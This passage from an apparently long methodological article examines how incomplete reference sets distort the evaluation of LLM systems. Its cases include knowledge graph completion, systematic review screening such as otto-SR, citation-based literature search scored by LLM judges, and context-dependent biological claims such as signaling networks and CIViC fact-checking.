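The logarithmic trend that Yang and colleagues derived is the general form of this result. Let *N* be the number of correct answers, β the share missing from the list and ℓ the share that the model recognises. If the omissions are random and neither β nor ℓ is very small, then:

MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(*N* + 2) + 0.577) / (β(*N* + 1))

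Doubling the model's strength, ℓ, always adds the same amount to the score, whether ℓ goes from 20% to 40% or from 50% to 100%. Hits@K, by contrast, rises normally while the model recognises fewer than *K* unlisted answers, then levels off almost completely. In the example, Hits@10 still separates the two models properly because there are only six unlisted answers.

Yang and colleagues also calculated how many queries are needed to keep the risk of chance reversing the order of two models below 5%. They assumed that each query has 43 correct answers, that 35% of these are missing from the reference set, and that the model recognises 70% of the correct answers. Under these assumptions, detecting a 5-point difference in strength takes at least 1,140 queries, and a 1-point difference takes 28,500.

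To test the theory on a graph with no missing facts, Yang and colleagues generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 entities and 192,532 facts, all of which follow from logical rules. They then deleted facts at random and scored 18 versions of four types of model. The scores levelled off as predicted, and some models scored lower than weaker ones. Metrics that put less weight on the top ranks, such as 1/log₂(rank + 1), reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting such a metric alongside MRR.

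If developers have used one type of model to fill gaps in a knowledge graph, the facts still missing will tend to be ones that this type cannot find. Its correct answers are then more likely to be listed than those of other types, so it will score higher than an equally good model of another type. Adding queries or using a more lenient metric won't remove this bias.

### When only one system's disagreements are reviewed

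Repairing a reference set can introduce the same bias. Suppose systems A and B each give 100 answers, of which 50 are listed, 30 are correct but unlisted and 20 are wrong. Both systems give 10 of the same unlisted correct answers. The reference has 100 entries, so each system has a precision and a recall of 50%. Reviewers then check only A's unmatched answers and add the 30 correct ones to the reference. A's precision rises to 80% and its recall to 62%. B's precision rises only to 60%, and its recall falls to 46%, although B is just as accurate as A.

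Li and colleagues extended Re-DocRED's test set by having GPT-3.5 propose relations in its own words and a second model translate them into DocRED's relation types. Human reviewers accepted 71% of the proposals, adding 2,078 relations to the existing 17,448. With these additions, the pipeline's measured precision rose from 24% to 73%. A nearly identical version, which differed only in how it described the relation types to the second model, rose from 24% to 43%. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the first version's better descriptions help. They may well help, but the reviewers had checked only that version's proposals. Correct relations proposed only by the other version could still be marked wrong, so the size of the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the descriptions help.

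Conventional models did worse against the longer list. One of the best, trained on Re-DocRED, found only 2% of the added relations, and its recall fell from 72% to 64%. The additions may all be valid, and the longer list is probably closer to the truth. But it is still incomplete, and its new entries come from one pipeline. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) describes omissions as pervasive in DocRED, Re-DocRED and this extension.

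Re-DocRED may have a milder form of the bias. JEREX, which was not used to propose Re-DocRED's candidates, gained slightly less from the new labels than the other models did, but such a small difference could have other causes.

Researchers can also introduce the bias while correcting honest mistakes. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026) built an LLM pipeline to extract measurements of drug-like molecules that make cells destroy a chosen protein. Two annotators reviewed each of the 307 records in the reference set, which came from 22 papers. When the pipeline disagreed with the reference, the researchers reread the paper and changed the reference if the pipeline was right. This affected about 5% of the records. The pipeline's F1 against the revised reference was 0.98 for one class of molecule and 0.93 for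 the other.

Rao and colleagues disclose the revision and checked every change against the source, so the new reference is more accurate than the old one. If every change turned a mismatch into a match, the revision raised F1 by roughly five points. That is too little to alter the conclusion that the pipeline works well, but it matters for the comparison with a rival method of writing the prompt, which scored 0.91 against the pipeline's 0.98. They mention no similar review of the rival's disagreements. It is somewhat reassuring that another LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.99 with the pipeline's prompt, so the corrections evidently didn't favour only GPT-5, the model behind the original pipeline.

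Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal a record that both the annotators and the pipeline missed. The pipeline's reported recall of 100% on the first class of molecules therefore means it found every record the annotators knew about, but the papers may contain others.

One-sided review does less harm when the aim is to understand a single system's errors. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, examined an LLM pipeline that labels passages with biological processes from the Gene Ontology. In 20 passages, 104 of its labels were missing from the reference. The researchers reread the passages and found that 18 of the 104 (17.3%) were valid. One was "photoreceptor cell outer segment organization", which the annotators could not have used because they finished in 2010 and the term entered the Gene Ontology in 2011.

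After removing the 18 valid labels, which would have distorted the breakdown, Liu and colleagues sorted the remaining 86 with FP-TAX, their classification of false positives. In 31 cases the LLM had inferred a broad process from a partial observation, and in 28 it had added a causal step that the passage doesn't state. The other 27 labels were at the wrong level of detail, came from an unrelated branch of the ontology, or were prompted by a keyword. The researchers also removed reference labels that the text didn't support, such as "visual perception" for a passage that mentions a "visual boundary" in mouse skin.

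The corrected reference would be a poor basis for ranking this pipeline against others, because every addition came from this pipeline's output. The 17.3% is also a rough figure, since it comes from one pipeline and 20 passages.

A blind review of several systems avoids giving one of them this advantage. The evaluator collects the unmatched answers from every system, merges duplicates and removes the systems' names. If there are too many to check, the evaluator draws a random sample from each system. Mixing in some answers that match the reference keeps reviewers from assuming that every answer is suspect, and can expose false entries in the reference. The reviewers judge every answer against the source under the same rules, and each verdict applies to all the systems that gave that answer. Kamalloo and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their blind review of question answering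 systems.

In the example of systems A and B, a blind review of both would add 50 answers to the reference, and each system would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 53%. Reviewers would have to check 90 different answers instead of 50, assuming the two systems made different mistakes. The review also has to continue as new systems appear, because a third system tested on the repaired reference would be at a disadvantage until someone reviewed its unmatched answers too.

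## Literature search and studies the reviewers missed

Evaluators of literature search tools often borrow a list that researchers compiled for another purpose, such as the studies included in a published systematic review or the citations in a single paper. Systematic reviewers try to include every eligible study, so a correct result missing from their list is often an oversight. Researchers writing an ordinary paper cite only what they need, and some of what they cite has little to do with their topic. They may have had no reason to mention a correct result that is missing from their citations.

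### How a study goes missing from a review

A systematic review answers a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using all the studies that meet criteria set in advance. In medicine, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, two or three researchers usually screen tens of thousands of papers by title and abstract, read the promising ones in full, and extract data from those that qualify. This typically takes 10 to 14 months. Many reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one statistical estimate.

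To test a screening tool, an evaluator gives it the records from a finished review and treats the included studies as the only correct answers. If a reviewer wrongly rejected an eligible study, a tool's decision to include it counts as a false positive. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomized trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. A reviewer working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, and a pair missed 3%. The trial used two published reviews to decide which studies were relevant, so it could not count any that those reviews had also missed.

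Reviews can also miss studies for reasons other than human error. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that repeated a meta-analysis of seven studies. The system included eight studies, five of which were on the original list, for a measured precision of 62.5%. One of the other three had appeared after the original search, and another was a preprint on ResearchGate, which the original reviewers had not searched. After examining the differences, the system's developers judged seven of the eight relevant, which raised precision to 87.5%. With only eight studies, each one changes precision by 12.5 percentage points.

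A review can also omit a study that its reviewers consider relevant. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* omits a 2021 paper because the reviewers could not get the full text without paying for it. They had found the paper while checking their AI-assisted screening, which had wrongly rejected it.

Each of these gaps calls for a different response from an evaluator.

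| Why the study is missing | Did the reviewers make a mistake? | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| It appeared after the search | No | Apply the same cut-off date to the tool |
| It was outside the sources searched | Not necessarily | Give the tool the same records |
| Nobody could get the full text | No | Leave it out of the scoring |
| A reviewer wrongly rejected it | Yes | Adjudicate the tool's extra inclusions |

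### Twelve Cochrane reviews repeated with an LLM

The largest effort to adjudicate such inclusions was part of the testing of otto-SR, a system that uses LLMs to screen papers, extract data and assess risk of bias. Christian Cao and colleagues describe it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, released in 2025 and later revised.

They first tested screening on 32,357 records from five published reviews, using the original reviewers' decisions as the reference. otto-SR kept 96.7% of the included studies and rejected 97.9% of the other records. Graduate-level researchers who screened for comparison kept 81.7% and rejected 98.1%.

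Specificity, the share of ineligible records that a tool rejects, hardly changes when the reference set is incomplete. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which the reviewers included 50. A tool keeps those 50 and another 50, of which 25 are eligible. Measured against the reviewers' list, its specificity is 99.5% and its precision is 50%. Once the 25 eligible studies the reviewers missed are counted as correct, the figures are 99.7% and 75%. A specificity of 97.9% therefore does little to help determine whether the extra studies a tool keeps are ineligible or are eligible studies the reviewers missed.

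In the last test, Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous medical reviews. The searches for these reviews returned 146,276 records. Two people checked every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. The system had found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 for the original authors, and had wrongly excluded a median of 0 eligible studies per review. Scored only against the original lists, those 114 correct inclusions would have had a precision of at most 56%.

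The 114 may still be incomplete, because people checked only the discrepancies and the searches may have missed some studies. In an extract from *Nature* that Price (2025) reproduces, Justin Clark of Bond University points out that otto-SR does not search for studies.

Some of the 50 or more additional studies probably appeared after the original searches, since Cao and colleagues "reproduced and updated" the reviews. The revised abstract doesn't separate these from the studies the original reviewers missed. The first version of the abstract, reproduced on the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with an interquartile range of 1 to 6.5. For 12 reviews, those quartiles imply at least 35 such studies. If the first version counted only studies that were available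 at the time of the original searches, and the counts did not change much in the revision, the original reviewers missed most of the additional studies.

Cao and colleagues also repeated the meta-analyses with otto-SR's studies and data, after two people had verified them. The results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A result is usually called significant when its 95% confidence interval excludes the value for no effect. Suppose ten studies give an average benefit of 0.20, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.42. Adding ten similar studies with the same average would narrow the interval to between 0.04 and 0.36, making the result significant. Additional studies can also remove significance if they find a smaller effect or disagree with one another.

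Missed studies may not have caused all three changes. Studies published later, or differences in the data extracted from studies already on the list, could have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the omissions, a researcher would have to keep the original data and cut-off date and add only the missed studies.

A single missed study can matter if it is large. While preparing *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the reviewers screened their records a second time and adjudicated the 250 on which the two screenings differed. They found three eligible studies that the first screening had missed, including one of 463,094 women in Germany.

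A smaller experiment suggests that the Cochrane result is not unusual. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes repeating a 2021 meta-analysis of 29 trials of treatments for advanced bowel cancer. Two LLM agents screened 1,784 clinical trial records. They agreed to include 14 and reject 1,670, and two people decided the remaining 100. The agents' 14 included two trials that were not in the original analysis, and the people accepted another 15 that were also missing from it. Some of these 17 may be newer than the original search. The people could limit their reading to 100 records only by trusting the agents whenever the two agreed.

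The project's web page says otto-SR repeated the Cochrane reviews in two days, compared with about 12 years of work for human reviewers. The two days may not include the human checks that confirmed the extra studies were eligible. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated review system, notes that Cao and colleagues report no cost data.

### Auditing what a model excluded

Reviewing the extra studies a tool includes can correct its measured precision but not its measured recall, because eligible studies may remain among the records that both the tool and the reviewers rejected. There can be tens of thousands of rejected abstracts, so some researchers check only a sample.

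Zabaleta and Lin (2026) built *SciLitBench* from their own review of methods for automating reviews. Their search returned 42,981 records. They labelled 2,000 by hand and used 1,800 of these to find a combination of LLMs that kept every relevant record. On the other 40,981, this combination kept 4,165, which the researchers checked by hand, and rejected 36,816, which the benchmark labels as exclusions. This reduced the reading by about 90%. The final list had 1,819 records that passed title and abstract screening.

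To check the rejected records, Zabaleta and Lin read a random sample of 500 and found two that the LLMs should have kept. Applied to all the rejected records, that 0.4% error rate implies about 147 missed papers. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 20 to 530. The list of 1,819 could therefore lack between 1% and 23% of the relevant records.

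The LLMs' perfect recall on the hand-labelled records doesn't rule out a gap of this size. At most 52 of those records were relevant, and a method that misses 7% of relevant records would have about a 2% chance of finding all 52. Zabaleta and Lin also chose this combination because it missed none of them, which makes its perfect score less informative.

These possible omissions don't affect their published comparison of 22 models on title and abstract screening, which used the hand-labelled records. But a developer who tests a new tool on the whole collection would be relying on exclusions made by earlier models, which would favour tools similar to those models.

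The audit may have missed some errors. When Zabaleta and Lin relabelled 250 of their hand-labelled records after 8 to 12 weeks, they agreed with their earlier decisions 99.6% of the time. This shows they were consistent, but they did not test whether an independent reviewer would agree with them. In the glucose monitoring review, the reviewers reread 100 of the 339 records that their AI-assisted screening had rejected and also found two errors. They rejected one of these again when they reread it, and accepted it only after another look.

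Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, explain why recall measured in an ordinary review is uncertain. Their review was about how people interpret one another's gaze. Two human and two LLM screenings covered the same 1,131 records, and the researchers sought the full text of every record that at least one screening had kept. They obtained 859 texts and judged 316 eligible. Another 63 texts were unavailable, and nobody checked the eligibility of the 209 records that all four screenings had rejected. Measured recall is the share of the 316 that a method found, so it is higher than true recall if the method missed other eligible studies.

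A later LLM run kept 13 of the 209 rejected records. Figalová and colleagues reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and found that 11 were clearly outside the review's scope, while the other two would have needed a full-text check. This result is much less favourable than otto-SR's, probably because all four earlier screenings had rejected these records. That left fewer eligible studies to find, so a larger share of what the new run added was wrong.

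Figalová and colleagues also report that seven of the 316 eligible records were each found by only one of nine screenings, always a human one. This may overstate the human advantage, because the lead reviewer found six of the seven and later decided which full texts were eligible. LLM runs also kept six eligible records that both human screenings had missed.

Other tests show that LLMs can badly misjudge studies that clearly belong in a review. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked GPT-5 to rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 recent Cochrane reviews by how likely each was to qualify. It placed 79.4% of the included studies' main publications in the top 15%. But 89% of all the abstracts ranked above the lowest-ranked main publication, and 96% ranked above the lowest-ranked supplementary publication (a category that includes study protocols). With ASReview,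 a tool that learns from a reviewer's decisions, reading up to 500 abstracts in each of ten reviews still missed 11% of the included publications.

These figures don't contradict otto-SR's results, because GPT-5 ranked abstracts, whereas otto-SR made yes-or-no decisions and could read full texts. A single low-ranked study is also enough to produce a figure like 96%. But the figures do show that a low ranking is weak evidence that a study is ineligible, so an evaluator shouldn't use an LLM's rejections to confirm that a reference list is complete.

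*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recommends weighting missed studies more heavily than wrong inclusions, and suggests a ratio of ten to one, because missing a study is usually worse than reading an irrelevant one. In a benchmark of 18 LLMs on three reviews, 46 of the 54 results missed more than half of the relevant papers. Gemma 7B, a small model, found none of the 172 relevant papers in one review but was still 96% accurate because nearly all the records were irrelevant.

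The weighting also reduces the penalty for finding unlisted studies. Suppose a reference lists 50 studies. Tool A finds 45 of them and adds 50 others, while tool B finds 40 and adds five. A's precision is 47% and B's is 89%. With the ten-to-one weighting, A's total penalty is 100 and B's is 105, so A scores slightly better even if all its additions are counted as errors. The weighting doesn't correct the list, however, and a tool that adds many irrelevant papers is penalized just as lightly.

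### A paper's citations as the reference

A paper's citation list is much easier to obtain than a systematic review. An evaluator can give a search tool a new paper without its bibliography and check how many of the cited works the tool finds.

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, did this with RollingEval-Jun25, a set of 250 computer science papers from June 2025, all newer than the training data of the LLMs in the study. In their pipeline, an LLM writes search queries, and a program collects the results and follows their references to find more papers. A re-ranker then ranks all the candidates. Keyword search alone found less than 20% of the cited works, however many results it returned. With the references added, the pipeline found more than 80% within its first 10,000 results.

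Precision was low, though, and even with the most precise re-ranker, only 16.8% of the first 20 results were in the paper's citation list. To check whether the rest were irrelevant, Sahu and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, grade both the human citations and the pipeline's results from 0 to 5. For a paper with 40 citations, the judge graded those 40 and each re-ranker's top 40. They counted a grade of 3 or higher as at least moderately relevant, and multiplied the grades by 20 to give scores out of 100.

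The comparison covered three re-rankers. Qwen3 converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The "debate" method has an LLM write arguments for and against citing each candidate before scoring it. The third averages the scores from the other two.

| Source of the list | Average score | Grade 3 or higher | Shares an author with the citing paper | By a past co-author of one of its authors |
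|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human citations | 51.2 | 51.4% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 | 62.4 | 86.0% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Debate + Qwen3 | 62.4 | 87.8% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Debate | 45.6 | 62.1% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The gap of about 35 points between the human lists and the two best re-rankers depends heavily on the cut-off for relevance. Of the human citations, 38.2% received grade 2, which is for papers that treat the subject as secondary. If grade 2 also counts as relevant, the human lists reach about 90% and the two best re-rankers reach 98% or more.

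The 51% figure covers only works the papers cited. To estimate what they omitted, we can compare the re-rankers' grades with their precision. The papers averaged about 37 graded citations each. For lists of that length, Qwen3's precision was probably between 16.8%, its score on the first 20 results, and 8.0%, its score on the first 100. Yet the judge rated 86% of its results relevant. If the judge was right, roughly 70% or more of the results were relevant but uncited, and coverage was at most about one fifth.

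The authors may have known about some of those papers, since they didn't need to cite everything relevant to their topic. A relevant paper they left out is a correct answer to "What is relevant to this work?" but not to "What did the authors cite?" Sahu and colleagues recommend reporting results for both questions, along with how varied the retrieved papers are and how closely their authors are connected to the citing paper's authors.

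Authors also have good reasons to cite works on other subjects. The judge gave low grades to the paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and to the one describing PyTorch, software many researchers use to build them. Authors should credit the methods and software they use, but a reader searching for related research would have little use for those papers. A search tool that omits them loses recall, even though leaving them out may be what its user wants.

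### Whether authors favour their colleagues

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether authors cite people they know. They report that humans were 2.5 times as likely as the best re-rankers to cite a direct collaborator. However, they formally define this category as papers that share at least one author with the citing paper, so it measures self-citation. For papers by someone who had previously written with one of the citing paper's authors, the rate was 7.0% for humans and 5.0% to 5.4% for the best re-rankers, which makes the human rate 1.3 to 1.4 times as high.

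A higher rate doesn't prove favouritism, because researchers often build on their own work and collaborate with people who study the same problems. The judge's scores support this explanation. Human citations that shared an author with the citing paper scored 56.1 on average, compared with about 51 for those by more distant authors. Removing the self-citations would therefore slightly lower the average for the human lists, which seems to contradict Sahu and colleagues' view that personal connections account for part of the relevance gap.

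### Whether the judge favours the re-rankers

The bigger difficulty is that the judge and the re-rankers use the same information. Both compare the full text of the citing paper with only the title and abstract of each candidate. The citing paper may cite a candidate for a dataset, a proof or a negative result that appears in the candidate's full text but not in its abstract.

This could produce a gap even if the re-rankers' choices were no more useful. For example, 1,000 papers might all be equally useful to an author but have abstracts that differ in how closely they resemble the author's own paper. A re-ranker picks the 40 whose abstracts resemble it most. The author picks 40 for other reasons, so the abstracts of those papers resemble it only as much as average. A judge who sees only the abstracts will prefer the re-ranker's list. Clarke and Dietz raised a similar objection to LLM judges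 in search engine tests.

Some results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The judge is a different model from Qwen3, and not every re-ranker benefited. The debate method had the same information as Qwen3, but its list had a lower average score than the human one. The human citations also support the judge's low score for the debate method, since only 9.6% of its first 20 results were in the citation lists, compared with 16.8% for Qwen3 and 14.7% for the combination. Qwen3 may be better at finding relevant papers, or its measure of similarity may just be closer to what the judge scores highly. The study cannot separate these explanations.

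Sahu and colleagues also did not compare any of the judge's grades with human ratings. They used only one model as the judge, and they acknowledge that its grades could change with a different model or prompt. Their analysis covers only computer science papers and only citations to works on arXiv, a preprint server, so the 51% figure may not hold for journal articles or other fields.

They suggest testing the judge against human ratings and giving it the sentences in which each work is cited. These sentences would help it recognise that citing Adam or PyTorch is appropriate, but uncited papers have no such sentences, so this change alone would favour the human lists. A blind review in which specialists read both cited and uncited papers in full would be fairer. The specialists would need to rate topical relevance separately from whether the citing paper ought to mention the work, because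 PyTorch would be off topic but should still be cited.

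## Biological claims that hold only in a given context

Context-specific biological claims often come with no written criteria for checking an answer that is missing from the reference set. For example, the answer and the reference set may both omit whether one protein activates another in heart muscle cells, in liver cells or in both. By contrast, when a search tool finds a study that a systematic review left out, someone can check the study against the review's written criteria.

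### How conditions thin out a reference set

Dozens of studies may support the claim "A activates B", while one or none supports "A activates B in heart muscle cells". Suppose a database lists 1,000 activations, each taken from a study of a single cell type. A benchmark that covers 20 cell types then has 20,000 possible claims of the form "A activates B in cell type C", and the database lists 1,000 of them. If each activation occurs in half of the cell types, 10,000 of the claims are true and the database lists a tenth of those. If the benchmark marks unlisted claims wrong, a system that made only true claims, spread evenly over the cell types, would have a measured precision of 10%.

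An evaluator can remove this penalty by ignoring the cell type and accepting any claim whose two proteins match an entry, but would then accept all 20,000 claims, half of which are false. A system that attached cell types at random would have a measured precision of 100% and a true precision of 50%.

Loose grading can also reward answers that only sound right. *PathGround* (2026) describes tests in which LLMs explain what a group of genes does. In these tests, a real pathway that is irrelevant to the genes and an invented "neuroinflammatory response pathway" can get similar scores if both mention inflammation.

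Conditions other than cell type also matter. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 categories of context that can make two valid findings look contradictory, including population, disease subtype, laboratory method and the strain of an organism. In its example, one claim is that a cut-off of 2 mg/L of the antibiotic colistin correctly identifies susceptible *Acinetobacter baumannii* bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and another is that the same cut-off misclassifies 30% of the resistant samples in a Thai study. Both claims can be true, but if a reference set listed only the Greek result, a grader that ignored location might mark the Thai one as false.

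An LLM judge may also fail to detect the difference in conditions. Hossain and colleagues used a small LLM to label pairs of claims with categories such as direct contradiction or difference in context. A model from another family gave the same label 64% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of only 0.20. Larger models may do better.

*BIOME-Bench* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by putting the conditions into the question. Each item gives a pathway, a biological condition, two molecules and the state of each, and the model picks the relation between the molecules from a fixed list. Because the question names the molecules, the model can't lose marks for naming an interaction missing from the reference set, but it also can't get credit for finding a new one, so the format doesn't suit testing discovery.

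### Three signaling networks

Tewari and colleagues asked LLMs to reconstruct networks that describe the enlargement of heart muscle cells, their response to stretch and the activation of fibroblasts. Curators had built each network from studies of particular cell types. The team gave GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the gene lists 20 entries at a time and ran each model ten times on each network.

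The models found 24% to 65% of the listed connections. They did well on molecules that bind to receptors and on pathways that many cells share, and worst on the last steps, where a signal switches particular genes on or off. Tewari and colleagues suggest that many of those steps are specific to the cell type. In the network for enlarged heart muscle cells, 33 of the 191 connections appeared in none of the 30 runs. The same models found 64% to 91% of the reactions in the central metabolism of *E. coli*, which has only one kind of cell and has been written about very widely.

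The models also named many connections that the curators had not listed. The prompt asked for direct interactions "supported by available literature" and gave no context except the name of the network, such as "cardiac hypertrophy". It did not tell the models to leave out interactions known only from other cells. A model could therefore follow the instructions, name an interaction that laboratories have demonstrated in kidney cells, and have that answer counted as a false positive. The label is fair only if the question is whether the molecules interact in heart muscle specifically.

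A reviewer of the first version, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, noticed that it reported only recall and asked for a measure of wrong answers. The reviewer also asked for a check on whether some of the "false positives" were plausible interactions that the curators had overlooked. The reviewer added that finding such interactions might be one of the most important things LLMs could contribute.

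Tewari and colleagues added precision and F1 but did not look up the extra connections in the literature. They found that Claude and GPT had named many of the same ones, and suggested investigating whether these were recent discoveries. The shared connections are a sensible place to start, but the models' agreement is weak evidence that the connections are real, since both models probably learned from many of the same papers and could repeat the same mistake.

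The reviewer also wanted the team to add unrelated genes to the lists and see whether the models would leave them out. Tewari and colleagues declined because knowledge of biological networks is always incomplete, so nobody can be sure that a gene doesn't belong to one. That is a good reason, but it applies equally to their precision figures, which they calculated as if every connection missing from the curated network were absent from the cell.

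### What the simulations can and cannot show

Tewari and colleagues tested whether the extra connections made the networks more useful, instead of checking them one by one. They converted each network into equations that predict what happens when an experimenter stimulates or blocks a molecule, and compared the predictions with published experiments. In the first test, they removed every connection that the curators had not listed.

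| Network | Listed connections | Share the models found | Experiments | Curated network correct | Models' networks correct, extras removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle enlargement | 191 | 38–64% | 114 | 95% | 6–33% |
| Fibroblast activation | 134 | 24–60% | 83 | 82% | 17–22% |
| Response to stretch | 125 | 29–65% | 171 | 78% | 6–15% |

The models' networks predicted far fewer experiments than their recall might suggest, probably because a signal has to pass through every connection in a chain. If a model recalled each connection 60% of the time, it would recall a complete chain of four only 13% of the time.

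When the team put the extra connections back, only the fibroblast network clearly improved. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular connection is real. Suppose a hormone raises the activity of a gene through a chain of four connections, and the model's network includes only three of them. The simulation will wrongly predict no change. Any extra connection that completes the chain, true or false, will correct the prediction. A denser network has more such connections, so the density of the Claude and GPT networks may explain the gain. Tewari and colleagues could have tested this by adding the same number of connections at random. If the models' extra connections had helped more than random ones, some of the models' connections would probably be real.

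The lack of improvement in the other two networks is equally hard to interpret. A real connection has no effect on the predictions if none of the experiments depends on it. The curated models also contain rules for molecules that respond only when two signals arrive together. The team could reuse those rules once the extra connections were removed, but no such rules existed for the extra connections themselves, so including a real connection could make the predictions worse.

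The simulations are a good test of whether a network predicts experiments. Estimating true precision requires checking individual connections against the literature. The models produced a few hundred connections for each network, so checking a random sample of those missing from the reference network would take a manageable amount of reading.

### Grading one claim at a time

An evaluator can check an LLM's answer by splitting it into separate claims and recording the conditions attached to each. The evaluator then retrieves papers that might bear on each claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted or, if the papers don't settle the matter, undetermined.

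In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) tested most of this procedure on CIViC, a public database of what genetic variants mean for cancer patients. Anyone can contribute an entry, and a small group of expert editors reviews it. Each entry links a paper to a claim and records the gene variant, disease, therapy and effect in separate fields, which keeps the claim's conditions explicit.

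For example, the drug vemurafenib shrinks many melanomas (a type of skin cancer) that carry the BRAF V600E mutation, but few colorectal tumours with the same mutation respond to the drug alone. If a model's answer includes both findings but the reference set lists only the melanoma result, the colorectal claim has no match.

The grader writes the second claim in the CIViC format as "BRAF V600E, colorectal cancer, vemurafenib alone, little response." It then searches for papers, splits them into short passages and ranks the passages by relevance to the claim. An LLM or an expert reads the top-ranked passages and chooses a label. The label depends on which study the search found and on whether the grader kept the disease in the claim.

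| Claim the grader recorded | Study found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tumours with the mutation rarely respond to the drug alone | Colorectal cancer trial | Supported |
| Colorectal tumours with the mutation rarely respond to the drug alone | Melanoma trial | Undetermined |
| Tumours with the mutation rarely respond to the drug alone | Melanoma trial | Contradicted |

In the last row, the grader made a correct claim false by dropping the word "colorectal". Dropping "alone" could do the same if the search then returned a trial that combined the drug with others.

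### The CIViC results

Reisle and colleagues built their test, CIViC-Fact, by having 13 experts mark the sentences in each paper that supported or contradicted an entry. This gave 1,434 claim-evidence pairs from 554 publications. The full text was essential because 61% of the clinically relevant claims in CIViC depend on results or tables that don't appear in the abstract.

The team then produced thousands of flawed claims by altering real ones. They swapped the stated effect for its opposite to create contradicted claims, and replaced the disease with a broader or narrower term to create claims labeled "not enough information", the benchmark's term for undetermined. A grader therefore has to treat evidence about one form of a disease as insufficient for a claim about another. These claims and other generated examples brought the dataset to about 10,600 pairs, split almost evenly among the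 three labels.

For the retrieval step, a program cut each paper into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters, and a ranking model chose the best five. Papers, like drug labels, often state the same fact in several places, so a passage that the experts had not marked could still be valid evidence. Reisle and colleagues reviewed a sample of 75 claims by hand and found the five passages sufficient for 70 of them (93%).

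Given the evidence the experts marked, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 72%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that the team had trained on the dataset, reached 89%. It reached 85% with automatically retrieved passages, but that test excluded the claims with not enough information.

The trained model probably leads partly because it learned the dataset's conventions, such as which changes of disease term make the evidence insufficient. Even older language models that can only assign labels reached 86% after training. The untrained models may also have scored lower because the instructions made them give the label before any explanation and limited the whole reply to 100 tokens (word fragments).

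The experts agreed on 78% of the labels, with a κ of 0.65. In 88% of their disagreements, one expert had chosen "not enough information". They often disagreed on how much a reader may infer from a passage that doesn't mention every condition, but seldom on whether a passage supported or contradicted a claim.

Reisle and colleagues also ran the trained model three times on each of 1,431 existing CIViC entries and flagged the 278 entries where at least one run disagreed with the curators. An expert could check 245 of these against the full text and found that 91 (37%) needed revision, already had a revision pending or had been rejected by the editors. The other 154 were sound, so a flag is a reason to review an entry but not to delete it.

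Of the 66 faulty entries that the editors had not already rejected, 29 were too broad or too narrow. One listed the disease as "Breast Cancer" when the paper reported a case of breast ductal carcinoma, and another listed the variant as "ECSCR expression" instead of "ECSCR overexpression". An answer that gave the correct disease or variant might not match these entries. Another 17 needed a combination of variants, which the database could not record before 2023, and 16 contained plain mistakes, such as colorectal cancer in place of melanoma.

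In a random sample of 90 entries, the experts found errors in 4 of the 14 that the model had flagged and 3 of the 76 that it had not. From this, Reisle and colleagues estimate that editors could catch 57% of all errors by reviewing 16% of the database. With only seven errors in the sample, the true share of errors caught could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

### When the grader has to find the papers

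Every CIViC entry names its source, but an LLM's unmatched claim may come with no source or the wrong one. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, measured how much harder this makes checking a claim. Their benchmark includes 406 claims about protein interactions from the curated databases SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB. The true claims are those curators accept. Most of the false ones are interactions that curators once listed and later removed, so they would have counted as correct answers under an older release.

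Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched the curators' for 60% of the claims when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and for 52% when it read the top five abstracts from a single search. In both cases it rejected too many claims because it treated a lack of support as evidence against them. In the search condition, this was in effect the closed-world assumption, with the five abstracts as the reference set.

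Ai and colleagues did better with ProClaim, a system that searches in several rounds. After each round it stores the relevant facts, each with its source and whether it supports the claim, and a separate model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. ProClaim matched the curators on 80% of the SIGNOR claims, gave no verdict on 12% and got 8% wrong. On ConnectomeDB it matched them on 78%, gave no verdict on 5% and got 17% wrong.

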